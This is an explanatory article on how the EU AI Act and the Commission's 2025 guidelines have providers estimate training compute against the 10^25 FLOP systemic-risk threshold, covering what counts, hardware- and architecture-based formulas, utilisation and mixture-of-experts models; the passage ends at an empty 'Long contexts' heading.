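# How the European Commission Accepts Estimates of Training Compute for General-Purpose AI Models

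## Why must AI companies estimate training compute, and what does the Commission's guidance cover?

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic that goes into making an AI model. It has legal consequences in the European Union under the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, in force since 1 August 2024), the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The Act has a chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks, such as writing, translating and programming, and which other companies can build into their own products. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 basic operations is legally presumed to be among the most capable, and its provider takes on extra duties. The provider is the company or body that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name.

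The provider must estimate the training compute itself, often before training begins. An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains how.

### The arithmetic of training

A language model is a very long chain of multiplications and additions. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers in it, and a large model has many billions of them. Training changes the parameters a little at a time until the model predicts its training data well. Text enters the model as tokens, short pieces that are often a word or part of a word.

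Each training step includes a forward pass and a backward pass. In the forward pass, the computer runs some tokens through the model to get a prediction. In the backward pass, it uses the error in that prediction to calculate how each parameter should change. The computer then adjusts the parameters slightly in that direction. Once the model is finished, answering a user's question requires only forward passes.

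Most of this work runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips originally designed for drawing images that do many calculations at once. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one addition or one multiplication. FLOP/s, which is easy to confuse with FLOP in print, is the number of these operations a chip does per second, so FLOP is to FLOP/s as distance is to speed.

The threshold of 10^25 FLOP is ten trillion trillion operations. For Nvidia's H100, a GPU that many AI companies have used for training, the Commission assumes a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s. One chip running nonstop at that speed would take about 320 years to reach the threshold, and ten thousand chips would take about 12 days. Real training runs take longer because none keeps its chips at peak speed throughout.

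Training comes in stages. Pre-training is the large first run, which uses a great deal of data to give the model its general abilities. Fine-tuning is further training that specialises or improves the model. Many developers also train on synthetic data, meaning data that an AI model has generated.

### From 10^25 FLOP to a notification

Article 51 of the AI Act determines which general-purpose models count as models "with systemic risk". Systemic risks are specific to the most advanced models, have a significant effect on the EU market and can spread widely through products built on those models. Under Article 51(1), a model is in this category if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". A model is also included if the Commission decides, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, that it has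 equivalent capabilities or impact. The Commission can make that decision on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts.

The first route would be hard to apply on its own, because the most advanced models become ordinary within a year. Article 51(2) provides a simpler test by presuming that a model has high-impact capabilities when the cumulative amount of computation used to train it is greater than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission explains that compute is useful because it combines the number of parameters and the number of training examples into one figure, which providers can estimate fairly easily. The Commission also concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do.

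Article 52(1) requires the provider to notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after the model meets the threshold, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. Providers have to estimate training compute in advance because of the second condition. According to Recital 112, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, companies plan training and allocate computing resources upfront, so they can know whether a model will meet the threshold before training is complete. The Commission therefore expects providers to estimate the cumulative training compute before the large pre-training run starts.

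If that first estimate meets the threshold, the provider notifies the Commission within two weeks. If it falls short, the provider should keep tracking the model's actual and expected compute during training and for the rest of the model's life. The Commission considers that life to begin with the large pre-training run and treats all later development by the same provider as part of the same model, whether it happens before or after release. A model that starts below the threshold can therefore cross it through further training.

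The duties on the far side are considerably heavier. Every provider of a general-purpose model must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. As a rule it must also keep technical documentation for the authorities and give information to companies that build on the model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists what systemic risk adds:

- evaluating the model, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
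- assessing and mitigating systemic risks at EU level;
- tracking serious incidents and reporting them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers;
- protecting the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack and theft.

A company that releases its model under a free and open-source licence also loses exemptions once the model is classified as having systemic risk. Below the threshold, it can be exempt from the documentation duties and, if it is based outside the EU, from appointing a representative there.

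Under Article 52(2), a provider can contest the classification by arguing, together with its notification, that its model exceptionally presents no systemic risk despite meeting the threshold. The burden of proof is on the provider, and making the argument does not suspend its duties, which apply from the moment the model meets the condition. The European Commission will not accept existing or planned safety measures as a reason to drop the classification, because the underlying risk still needs managing. When it judges whether a model is among the most advanced, the Commission will consider how far the model's training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, along with benchmark results and other evidence. The size of the estimate therefore matters to a provider contesting the classification, even if its model is well over the threshold.

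### Legal status and the 2026 amendments

The Commission published the guidelines on 18 July 2025, about two weeks before the obligations for general-purpose models began to apply. It had held a public consultation from 22 April to 22 May, shown an earlier version to the member states on 30 June, and taken advice from a pool of experts at its Joint Research Centre. In July it approved the content of an English draft, but it could not formally adopt the guidelines until they had been translated. The download page, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), now offers the text in all 24 official languages and gives 18 July 2025 as its only date.

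The paragraph numbers in the July text don't match some of its cross-references. For example, the text cites paragraph 115 for the meaning of "training compute", but the definition is in paragraph 118. The mismatch probably arose because three earlier list items were numbered as paragraphs. In a corrected version, the rules on what to count would be in paragraphs 115 to 119 instead of 118 to 122.

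The guidelines do not bind providers. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, and the European Commission adds that each case will need its own assessment. But the Commission is the sole enforcer of the Act's rules for general-purpose models, and it will base its enforcement on the interpretation in the guidelines. A provider that counts training compute differently would have to defend its count to the Commission, which can fine it, and perhaps later in court.

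The rules took effect in steps, according to the European Commission's policy page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The obligations, including the duty to notify, have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission's enforcement powers followed a year later, and Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported that the Commission confirmed on 31 July 2026 that it would start using them on schedule. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

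In between, EU lawmakers amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation is dated 8 July 2026 and appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July. It entered into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). It is best known for postponing the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, to December 2027 and August 2028. It contains no such delay for general-purpose models.

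The amendments did not change the provisions that matter for training compute. The list of amendments skips from Article 50 to Article 56(6), so Articles 51 to 55 keep the 10^25 threshold and the two-week deadline. Annex XIII is also unchanged. The lawmakers rewrote Article 97, which governs the Commission's delegated powers, but kept the power under Article 51(3) to adjust the threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the Council can block. That power runs for five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects.

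Paragraph 99 of the guidelines is now out of date because it refers to the Commission's power to approve a code of practice through an implementing act, which the new Article 56(6) no longer grants. This does not affect how to count operations. As of early December 2026, there is no sign of a change to the threshold or a revised edition of the guidelines, though the Commission has reserved the right to amend or withdraw the guidelines in light of experience, technical developments or court rulings.

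### What goes into the total

The annex has three parts, which cover what compute to count, how to count it, and worked calculations for eight example models. Providers may choose any method whose result they judge accurate within 30%. The Commission describes two methods, one based on the chips used and one based on the model's design.

The annex also applies to two other thresholds in the guidelines. A model that can generate language, or images or video from text, normally counts as a general-purpose AI model if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP. A company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute.

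The meaning of "training compute" depends on the model. For a general-purpose model without systemic risk, the European Commission counts only the compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. To find out whether a model has systemic risk, a provider must use the wider, cumulative figure. Recital 111 of the Act describes this as the computation used across the activities intended to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, including pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The Commission considers a complete list of these activities impossible because the techniques change too fast. As a general rule, it says providers should include all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. It then gives the following cases.

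| Use of compute | In the cumulative total? | Paragraph (July 2025 text) |
|---|---|---|
| Any training that directly updates the model's parameters | Yes | 119 |
| Generating synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, including samples the provider discards | Yes | 120 |
| Earlier training of weights that the provider merges, averages or uses as a starting point | Yes | 121 |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No | 122 |
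| Purely diagnostic work, such as model evaluations and red-teaming | No | 122 |
| Research that helps only through what people learn from it, including failed synthetic-data experiments | No | 122 |
| Training the parent model used in distillation | No | 122 |
| Training auxiliary models, such as reward models and value functions | No | 122 |
| Recomputing activations to save memory | No | 122 |

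Weights are, for this purpose, the same as parameters. A provider that builds on existing weights that took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train starts its count at that figure rather than at zero. Red-teaming means attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses. Distillation means training one model, usually a smaller one, to imitate another, called the parent. A reward model scores the main model's answers during training so that good answers become more likely, and a value function predicts how high those scores will be.

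Activations are the intermediate results of a forward pass. The backward pass needs them, but storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and recalculate them later. The chips perform these extra operations, but the provider may leave them out of the total.

Discarded synthetic data appears on both sides of the table because the compute used to generate it counts only if something from the same batch went into the model. In the Commission's example, a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. The compute for all 100 counts, because the provider needed all of them to find those 10. If an experiment in generating data fails and the provider throws away the results, the compute does not count, because the experiment contributed to the model only through what its developers learned.

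Near the threshold, these rules can determine whether a provider has to notify the Commission. Suppose a provider plans to spend 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP on pre-training, 0.8 × 10^24 on fine-tuning, and 0.9 × 10^24 on generating private synthetic data, of which it will keep one sample in ten. The compute for the discarded samples counts too, so the total is 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP and the provider has to notify. If it counted only the samples it kept, it would get about 9.3 × 10^24 and wrongly conclude that it was below the threshold. A further 0.5 × 10^24 FLOP for evaluations and for training a reward model would not count toward the total.

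## How does the hardware-based estimate work?

The hardware-based approach starts from the machines. A provider works out how many operations its chips could have performed in the time they spent on training, then scales that figure down to what they achieved. The European Commission gives the formula as

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute in FLOP. N is the number of chips, L is the time the chips are in use, in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s, and U is the average utilisation, the share of peak speed that the run achieves. The Commission accepts expected values as well as measured ones, so a provider can use the formula before or after a run.

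### The four inputs

N can cover GPUs or any other hardware units. It should include only the chips used in the run, which may be fewer than the provider has installed. Reflection, an AI company, keeps eight of the 72 chips in each rack as spares for lower-priority jobs, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Its pre-training run used 6,144 chips. Counting every chip in those racks would give 6,912 and raise the estimate by an eighth.

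Developers often publish the product of N and L as chip-hours. The formula uses only this product, so the published figure is enough once it is converted to chip-seconds, at 3,600 per chip-hour. Excluding work that does not count, such as evaluations, is harder. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) warn that usage figures for a GPU do not separate two processes running on it at once. A provider that wants to exclude one of them would need to run it on separate hardware.

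H comes from the manufacturer, usually in TFLOP/s (trillions of FLOP/s). U stays below 100% because chips wait for data to arrive from memory and some calculations cannot start until others have finished. Erben and colleagues put the usual range for language models at 20% to 60%.

One of the Commission's two examples of this method is Model B, an image generator with one billion parameters. Its developer reported 200,000 chip-hours on A100s, an older Nvidia GPU. That is 7.2 × 10^8 chip-seconds. At an assumed peak of 300 TFLOP/s, the chips could have performed 2.16 × 10^23 operations. The Commission assumes 50% utilisation, which gives 1.08 × 10^23, or about 10^23 FLOP.

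Model H, a language model of the same size, took 370,000 H100-hours to train. At 989 TFLOP/s and again 50% utilisation, that comes to 6.59 × 10^23 FLOP, which the Commission gives as 6.5 × 10^23.

The hours in both examples come from the models' published documentation, but the 50% is an assumption. In its April 2025 draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, the AI Office estimated 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP for the same image model. It used the same 200,000 hours but took a figure of 56% from the documentation of a different model.

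### When the chips change during training

A single multiplication works if all the chips run for the whole of training. If the number of chips changes, the European Commission lets the provider apply the formula to each period in which the number stays constant and add up the results. Together, the periods must cover the full duration of training.

In *EngGPT2*, Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues (2026) published a calculation of this kind for a language model from the Italian company Engineering Group. They trained the model on A100s, took 312 TFLOP/s as the peak speed, and measured utilisation separately for each phase.

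| Phase | A100 hours | Average utilisation | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 235,000 | 21% | 5.5 × 10^22 |
| Training on long texts | 2,000 | 14% | 3.1 × 10^20 |
| Mid-training on selected data | 12,000 | 8% | 1.1 × 10^21 |
| Fine-tuning and other post-training | 4,000 | below 10% | 3.6 × 10^20 |
| Total | 253,000 | | 5.7 × 10^22 |

Pre-training accounts for about 97% of the total, so errors in the later phases hardly matter here. An error in the main utilisation figure would matter a great deal. If the company had applied the annex's 50% to all 253,000 hours, it would have reported 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP. That is above the 10^23 line at which the Commission normally regards a text model as general-purpose, while the measured figure is below it. (The company classifies its model as general-purpose anyway.)

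For a cluster with several types of chip, the Commission tells providers to average the peak speeds, weighted by the number of chips of each type. For example, a cluster of 6,000 H100s at 989 TFLOP/s and 2,000 A100s at 312 TFLOP/s has a weighted average of about 820 TFLOP/s, and N is 8,000.

This shortcut is exact only if both types achieve the same utilisation. If the H100s run at 30% utilisation and the A100s at 45%, the average over all 8,000 chips is 33.75%. Multiplying the averages together then overstates the compute by about 7%, because the A100s have higher utilisation but are slower chips. A provider can avoid the error by calculating each type separately and adding the results.

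### A run close to the threshold

Suppose a provider trains a model on 8,192 H100s for 35 days. That is 3.02 million seconds, or about 2.48 × 10^10 chip-seconds. At 989 TFLOP/s per chip, the cluster could perform 2.45 × 10^25 operations in that time.

The training compute is 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP at 35% utilisation, 9.8 × 10^24 at 40% and 1.1 × 10^25 at 45%. It crosses the threshold at about 41%. Each percentage point of utilisation adds 2.45 × 10^23 FLOP, more than the Commission's whole estimate for Model B.

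Some providers can leave utilisation out of the estimate. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, an industry body's guidance on measuring training compute, allows a rough version of the method that multiplies chip-days by peak speed. This is the same as setting U to 100%, so it gives an upper limit as long as the peak speed is right.

*Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, uses this limit as a check alongside the annex's formula. For the largest model, the limit is 7.1 × 10^23 FLOP, which assumes the chips ran at full speed, so no plausible utilisation figure could bring the estimate near 10^25. For the 8,192-chip run, the limit is well over the threshold, so it can't show whether the run's actual compute crossed it.

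### Peak speed depends on the number format

A chip's peak speed depends on the format of the numbers it processes. A GPU can usually do twice as many operations per second in a format with half as many bits. Much training uses BF16, a 16-bit format, but some developers now do part of the work in 8-bit or 4-bit formats (FP8 and FP4).

*Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) shows how the H100's peak of 989 TFLOP/s is calculated. The chip has 132 processing blocks, each of which can do 4,096 16-bit operations per clock cycle in its tensor cores, the circuits that multiply matrices. The tensor cores run at up to 1.83 billion cycles per second. Multiplying these three numbers gives 989 trillion operations per second. In FP8, the peak doubles to 1,978 TFLOP/s.

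Even using the wrong clock speed can cause an error. The parts of the H100 other than its tensor cores run at up to 1.98 billion cycles per second. Using that figure for the tensor cores would give about 1,070 TFLOP/s, which is 8% too high.

Nvidia's data sheets also quote speeds for sparse matrices, in which two of every four numbers are zero and the chip skips them. These speeds are double those for ordinary, "dense" matrices. For the H100 in a 16-bit format, the sparse figure is about 1,979 TFLOP/s, almost identical to the dense figure for FP8, so a reader can't tell from the number alone which one a provider has used. If a provider trains with dense matrices and measures utilisation against the dense peak, but then uses the sparse peak in its calculation, its estimate will be twice as high as it should be. The AI Office specified in a footnote to the April draft that its A100 figure assumed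 BF16 "with no sparsity", but the July text has no such note.

The definition of an operation also has to be consistent throughout the estimate. Chips often perform a multiplication and an addition as one combined instruction. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* points out that chip specifications usually count this as two operations, but some measuring software counts it as one. An estimate that mixes the two conventions can come out at half the correct value.

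In the April draft, the European Commission told providers to average the peak speed over number formats as well as chip types, but it dropped formats from the final text. All operations still count equally, whatever their precision, so an 8-bit multiplication counts as much as a 16-bit one, although it takes half the time. This rule doesn't specify which peak speed a provider should use for a run that mixes formats.

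If each phase uses only one format, the provider can use that format's peak for the phase. When a phase mixes formats, Pedersen and colleagues use an effective peak weighted by the time spent on each. Suppose half the operations on an H100 are in BF16 and half in FP8. The BF16 half takes twice as long, so the effective peak is about 1,319 TFLOP/s. A simple average would give 1,484, which is 12.5% too high. The April draft did not specify whether to weight by operations or by time, and weighting by operations would have produced this error.

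When work in different formats shares a chip and the provider can't separate it, Erben and colleagues suggest a cautious alternative, using the peak for the smallest format. In the example, that peak is 1,978 TFLOP/s, 50% above the effective peak. They accept that this may overestimate the compute.

In every case, H must be the same peak speed that was used to calculate U. Utilisation is the achieved speed divided by a peak speed, so multiplying it by that peak gives back the achieved speed, while any other peak gives a wrong answer. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026), for example, measures FP4 training against the chip's BF16 peak of 2,500 TFLOP/s, so the "utilisation" can exceed 100%.

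If such a chip achieves 3,000 TFLOP/s, it is running at 120% of its BF16 peak, or 30% of an FP4 peak of 10,000 TFLOP/s. Multiplying either percentage by its own peak gives the correct result. Multiplying 120% by the FP4 peak would give four times the correct amount of compute, and multiplying 30% by the BF16 peak would give a quarter of it.

Pedersen and colleagues saw the effect on a run with 6,144 GPUs. When the engineers switched from mixed formats to BF16 alone, the operations per second stayed roughly constant but utilisation rose, because the peak in the denominator had fallen.

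### Three meanings of utilisation

The European Commission describes U only as "the average percentage of GPU utilisation". Engineers use that phrase, or similar ones, for three different quantities.

Monitoring software usually reports the share of time in which the chip is running something. A chip that spends most of a second waiting for data can still count as busy for the whole second. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) notes that when moving data is the bottleneck, this figure can stay high while useful arithmetic drops. This makes it the wrong figure for the formula, even though its name most closely matches the Commission's wording.

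The other two measures, model FLOP utilisation and hardware FLOP utilisation, compare the rate of arithmetic with the chip's peak rate. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) defines both. Model FLOP utilisation counts only the operations that one forward and one backward pass require, regardless of how the software carries them out. Hardware FLOP utilisation also counts operations that the chips repeat, in particular to recompute activations.

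The gap between hardware utilisation and model utilisation depends on how much the software recomputes. A backward pass takes about twice as many operations as a forward pass, so if a forward pass is one unit of computation, a normal step takes three. Recomputing all the activations repeats the forward pass and raises the total to four, which makes hardware utilisation a third higher than model utilisation. The 2022 paper's more selective method adds much less. For texts of 8,192 tokens and a model whose layers are 16,384 numbers wide, its formula gives an increase of about 8%.

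Model FLOP utilisation is the measure that fits the guidelines, because the Commission does not require providers to count recomputation. The Frontier Model Forum also excludes recomputation, because the extra operations do not make the model more capable. Erben and colleagues also use model FLOP utilisation when they explain the hardware formula.

For the 8,192-chip run, whether the provider has to notify the Commission can depend on the choice. Suppose the chips are busy 95% of the time, hardware FLOP utilisation is 45%, and the software recomputes all activations.

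| Figure used for U | Value | Resulting estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time busy | 95% | 2.3 × 10^25 |
| Hardware FLOP utilisation | 45% | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Model FLOP utilisation | 34% | 8.3 × 10^24 |

Only the last figure is below the threshold. Leaving out recomputation is optional, so a provider could report the higher hardware figure, but it would then be notifying the Commission of a model that the rules place below the threshold.

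Pedersen and colleagues describe a training run that used 256 GPUs for a model that generates images and video. The training software reported 26% utilisation, while counters built into the chips showed 34%. The software had left out recomputation, and including it raised the figure to 33%. Nvidia's engineers treated the omission as an error to fix, but the original 26% would have been the better input under the Commission's rules because it excludes recomputation.

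A hardware-based estimate that uses model FLOP utilisation often provides no independent check on a count based on the model's design. Software usually calculates this utilisation by multiplying the number of tokens per second by the operations each token should require, then dividing by the peak speed. The hardware formula multiplies the result by the peak speed and the time, which cancels the division and turns tokens per second into total tokens. The estimate is then the number of tokens times the operations per token, which is the design-based count, with any mistakes it contains.

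Those mistakes can be large. Software reported 54% utilisation for one job on 288 GPUs, apparently among the best in Nvidia's fleet, but the chip counters showed 26%. Pedersen and colleagues found that the software's calculation used widths that were too large for parts of the model. With the correct widths, the reported figure fell to 18%. A hardware-based estimate using the original figure would have been almost three times too high.

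Chip counters avoid this problem because they measure how often the tensor cores are active, which requires no information about the model. But they also count recomputation and the extra operations from padding matrices to convenient sizes. The padding averaged 2–3% for large, well-aligned matrices. A provider could therefore start from the counters and subtract recomputation.

*Thomson* shows why it matters which utilisation figure a provider has used. Its estimate for the largest model assumes utilisation of 85% in one stage and 56% in another, based on measurements of a smaller model. The 85% is far above the 20–60% that Erben and colleagues consider normal for model FLOP utilisation. The resulting estimate is 2.2 times what it would be at a uniform 30%, which the report calls a conservative assumption. For a compute threshold, though, assuming low utilisation is less cautious because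 it lowers the estimate.

### Utilisation in recent training runs

The annex's 50% utilization is high for a large training run. Meta's Llama 3.1, from 2024, reached 38–43% on H100s, according to *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026). That range includes the 41% crossing point in the 8,192-chip example.

Most of the figures from 2025 and 2026 are lower. Pedersen and colleagues examined 608 training jobs that an internal research group ran in August and September 2025, and found an average of 25%. The 1,024-GPU jobs averaged 35%, and the largest, with 5,888 GPUs, 14%. A separate review of Nvidia's clusters found about 20%, while the reviewers considered 35–50% healthy. Small runs can reach higher percentages. *Neurograf v1* (2026) reports 48–52% for medium-sized models in a Romanian-language family, trained on four H100s.

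For Apertus, an open model with 70 billion parameters, the utilisation figure depends on which GPU hours are counted. *Apertus* (2025) estimates that the main run used 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP and about 6 million GPU hours, which implies about 32% utilisation at 989 TFLOP/s per GPU. Those hours exclude failures, downtime and some other overheads. The developers thought a realistic repeat, including overheads, would take 4,096 GPUs about 90 days, or 8.8 million GPU hours. With that total, the same compute implies only 21% utilisation.

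The table applies some of these rates to the 8,192-chip run.

| Source of the rate | Chips | Utilisation | 35 days on 8,192 H100s (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Neurograf v1*, medium-sized models | 4 H100s | 48–52% | 1.2–1.3 × 10^25 |
| Llama 3.1 | H100s | 38–43% | 0.93–1.05 × 10^25 |
| Pedersen and colleagues, 1,024-GPU jobs | 1,024 H100s | 35% | 8.6 × 10^24 |
| *Apertus*, hours without overheads | up to 4,096 GPUs | about 32% | 7.8 × 10^24 |
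| Ciarfaglia and colleagues, pre-training | up to 512 A100s | 21% | 5.1 × 10^24 |
| *Beam Model Technical Report*, average while training | 6,144 GB300s | 18% | 4.4 × 10^24 |

Reflection's Beam run shows why L and U must cover the same period. Pre-training lasted 21.9 days on GB300s, a newer Nvidia chip for which the company used a BF16 peak of 2,250 TFLOP/s. At peak speed, the cluster could have performed 2.6 × 10^25 operations in that time. Utilisation was 21% when training ran steadily but averaged 18%, because the run took time to return to its steady speed after each of its 103 restarts. Only 77% of the 21.9 days went into steps that contributed to the final model.

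Multiplying the full capacity by 21% gives 5.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and multiplying it by 18% gives 4.7 × 10^24. Both results are too high because the percentages are rates for active training, while the full period includes interruptions. If L is the full 21.9 days, U should be 18% of 77%, or about 14%, which gives 3.6 × 10^24. Using the annex's 50% would have given 1.3 × 10^25 and put pre-training alone over the threshold.

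The lower figure also leaves out training steps lost when the run crashed and went back to an earlier saved copy. The guidelines do not mention such steps, but leaving them out seems reasonable because they contribute nothing to the finished model's capabilities.

Beam's cumulative total also includes the reinforcement learning that followed pre-training, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from scores. Reflection ran this phase on about 10,500 GB300s for about four weeks. At the same BF16 peak, those chips could have performed about 5.7 × 10^25 operations, more than twice the capacity of the pre-training run. Most of the chips generated the model's attempts, and the rest updated its parameters. If the generated attempts count as private synthetic data, an average utilisation of just over 11% in this phase would bring the total to 10^25 FLOP. Ciarfaglia and colleagues measured utilisation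 below 10% in their own post-training, partly because generating text one token at a time leaves much of the chip idle.

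## How does the architecture-based estimate work, and where does its short formula fail?

The architecture-based approach starts from the model's design instead of the chips. A provider works out how many operations the model needs to process its training data. For models that learn through forward and backward passes, which today means essentially all general-purpose models, the European Commission gives a general rule:

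C = number of forward passes × operations per full pass

A full pass is a forward pass together with its backward pass. To apply this rule exactly, a provider has to add up the operations in every part of the model. For some language models, the Commission also offers a shortcut, the 6PD formula:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which the Commission cites, used this approximation to study how language models improve with size. *Transformer Math*, a guide from the AI research group EleutherAI, presents it as the basic equation for training compute, using the same letters.

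### Where the six comes from

The formula is meant for transformers, the design behind almost all current language models. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, whose length is called the model's width, and passes that list through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the list by large matrices, and the entries of these matrices make up nearly all of the model's parameters.

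For each token in the forward pass, the chip multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running sum. That is two operations per parameter, or 2P operations per token for a model with P parameters.

The backward pass needs two calculations, each the same size as the forward pass. The first finds how the error depends on a layer's inputs, which is needed to continue the correction to the layer before, and the second finds how the error depends on the layer's own parameters. Together they take 4P operations per token, which brings the total for the forward and backward passes to 6P per token, or 6PD for the whole run.

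This breakdown also gives the compute needed to train only part of a model. Parameters that the developer has frozen don't need the second backward calculation, so Erben and colleagues count four operations per token for each of them instead of six. If a provider fine-tunes a tenth of a model's parameters and the error still has to travel back through all the layers, the average is 4.2 operations per parameter per token, which is 70% of the compute needed to update every parameter.

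The formula leaves out operations on single numbers, such as rescaling a layer's output. Erben and colleagues consider these too few to matter. A hardware-based estimate can include them automatically.

The Commission's Model A is a simple case. It has 3.8 billion parameters, so each token takes 7.6 billion operations in the forward pass and 15.2 billion in the backward pass. Its developer trained it on 3.3 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

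D counts a token every time the model trains on it. Model G, for example, has 2.6 billion parameters, and its developer trained it on 61 billion tokens for 164 epochs, or complete passes through the dataset, so D is about 10 trillion. The estimated training compute is 1.56 × 10^23 FLOP, which the Commission gives as 1.5 × 10^23.

If the provider had entered 61 billion for D, it would have reported 9.5 × 10^20 FLOP, which is too low by a factor of 164 and far below the 10^23 FLOP threshold for general-purpose models. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the method page for its database of AI models, includes the number of epochs as a separate factor. This gives the same answer if D means the size of the dataset, but a provider that already counted every epoch in D would multiply by 164 twice.

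### Which parameters to include

The Commission defines P as the total number of parameters. Kaplan and colleagues left the embeddings out of their parameter count. The embeddings are a table with one row of numbers for each token in the model's vocabulary, and the model looks up a row for each token it reads, which requires no multiplication. Kaplan and colleagues also left out the multiplications in the final step, when the model compares its output with every entry in the vocabulary to predict the next token. Some models reuse the embedding table for this step, while others have a second table.

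Researchers commonly count parameters both with and without embeddings. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that the 2022 "Chinchilla" study of how language models scale counted all parameters, whereas Kaplan and colleagues had excluded embeddings. The Commission's text mixes the two methods, because a footnote describes 6PD as the "non-embedding compute" although P includes all parameters.

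The 6PD formula can overestimate compute when it counts embedding parameters, as it does for the original transformer, a translation model from 2017. Epoch AI added up that model's operations layer by layer and got 3.1 × 10^8 FLOP per token for the forward pass. Multiplying by three to include the backward pass, and by 7.5 billion training tokens, gives 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP. The 6PD formula with all 213 million parameters gives 9.6 × 10^18, which is 38% higher. Without the 62 million parameters in the two embedding tables, it gives 6.8 × 10^18, within 3% of the detailed count.

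Counting the embedding table affects the estimate less as models grow. For a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the table has about 260 million parameters at a width of 2,048, more than a quarter of a one-billion-parameter model. At a width of 10,240, it has 1.3 billion, about 1% of a 100-billion-parameter model. A provider near the 10^23 threshold should therefore leave out a table used only for lookups. The choice hardly matters for a large dense model near 10^25.

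### Mixture-of-experts models

In a dense model, every token uses every parameter. A mixture-of-experts model divides much of each layer into separate blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes such a model, with 129 experts and 102.6 billion parameters. Each token uses only 12 billion of those parameters, which are called its active parameters.

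The AI Office's April 2025 draft defined P as the parameters "active per forward pass" and offered the formula for large transformers in general. The Commission's final text, published in July, defines P as the total number of parameters but offers the formula only for "some dense" large language models. The two definitions give the same number for a dense model. A provider that overlooked the word "dense" and used total parameters for a mixture-of-experts model could overestimate its training compute by a factor of 30.

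The table shows the difference for four recent open models. The figures for the two largest families come from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, and *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026).

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | 6PD with active parameters (FLOP) | 6PD with total parameters (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 3.2 × 10^26 |
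| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 5.5 × 10^25 |
| Trinity Large | 400 billion | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10^24 | 4.1 × 10^25 |
| Solar Open | 102.6 billion | 12 billion | 20 trillion (planned) | 1.4 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^25 |

For all four models, the formula gives less than 10^25 FLOP if P is active parameters and more if P is total parameters, so the definition of P alone would determine whether their pre-training crossed the systemic-risk threshold.

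For mixture-of-experts models, the right parameter count includes only active parameters. The July text has no short formula for these models, so they fall under the general rule, which counts the operations in each pass. An expert performs no operations on tokens that are not routed to it. Erben and colleagues and Epoch AI also count only the active experts. A provider can still use 6PD with active parameters as an approximation, because the Commission accepts any sufficiently accurate method.

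An approximation can't settle whether DeepSeek-V4-Pro crosses the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The estimate of 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP is only 3% below it and leaves out attention, which the next part explains, and any training after pre-training. DeepSeek also trains extra modules to predict more than one token ahead, which a published count of active parameters may not include. Just over 3% more compute from any of these sources would take the model past the threshold.

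Some developers build a mixture-of-experts model out of models they have already trained. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the largest training compute figure among those models, partly because combining models does not necessarily create new abilities. If ten models took 10^25 FLOP each, the combined model would count as 10^25. The Commission's rule on combined weights is stricter and points to the sum, 10^26.

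Other designs save operations within each matrix. If a developer sets half the entries to zero and the chip skips them, Erben and colleagues count only the rest. They also discuss BitNet, a design that replaces most multiplications with additions, and suggest that its coefficient could fall from 6 to as little as 0.16. But they calculated that figure from the energy each operation uses, so it does not fit the Commission's rule that all operations count equally, however little energy they use.

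### Long contexts

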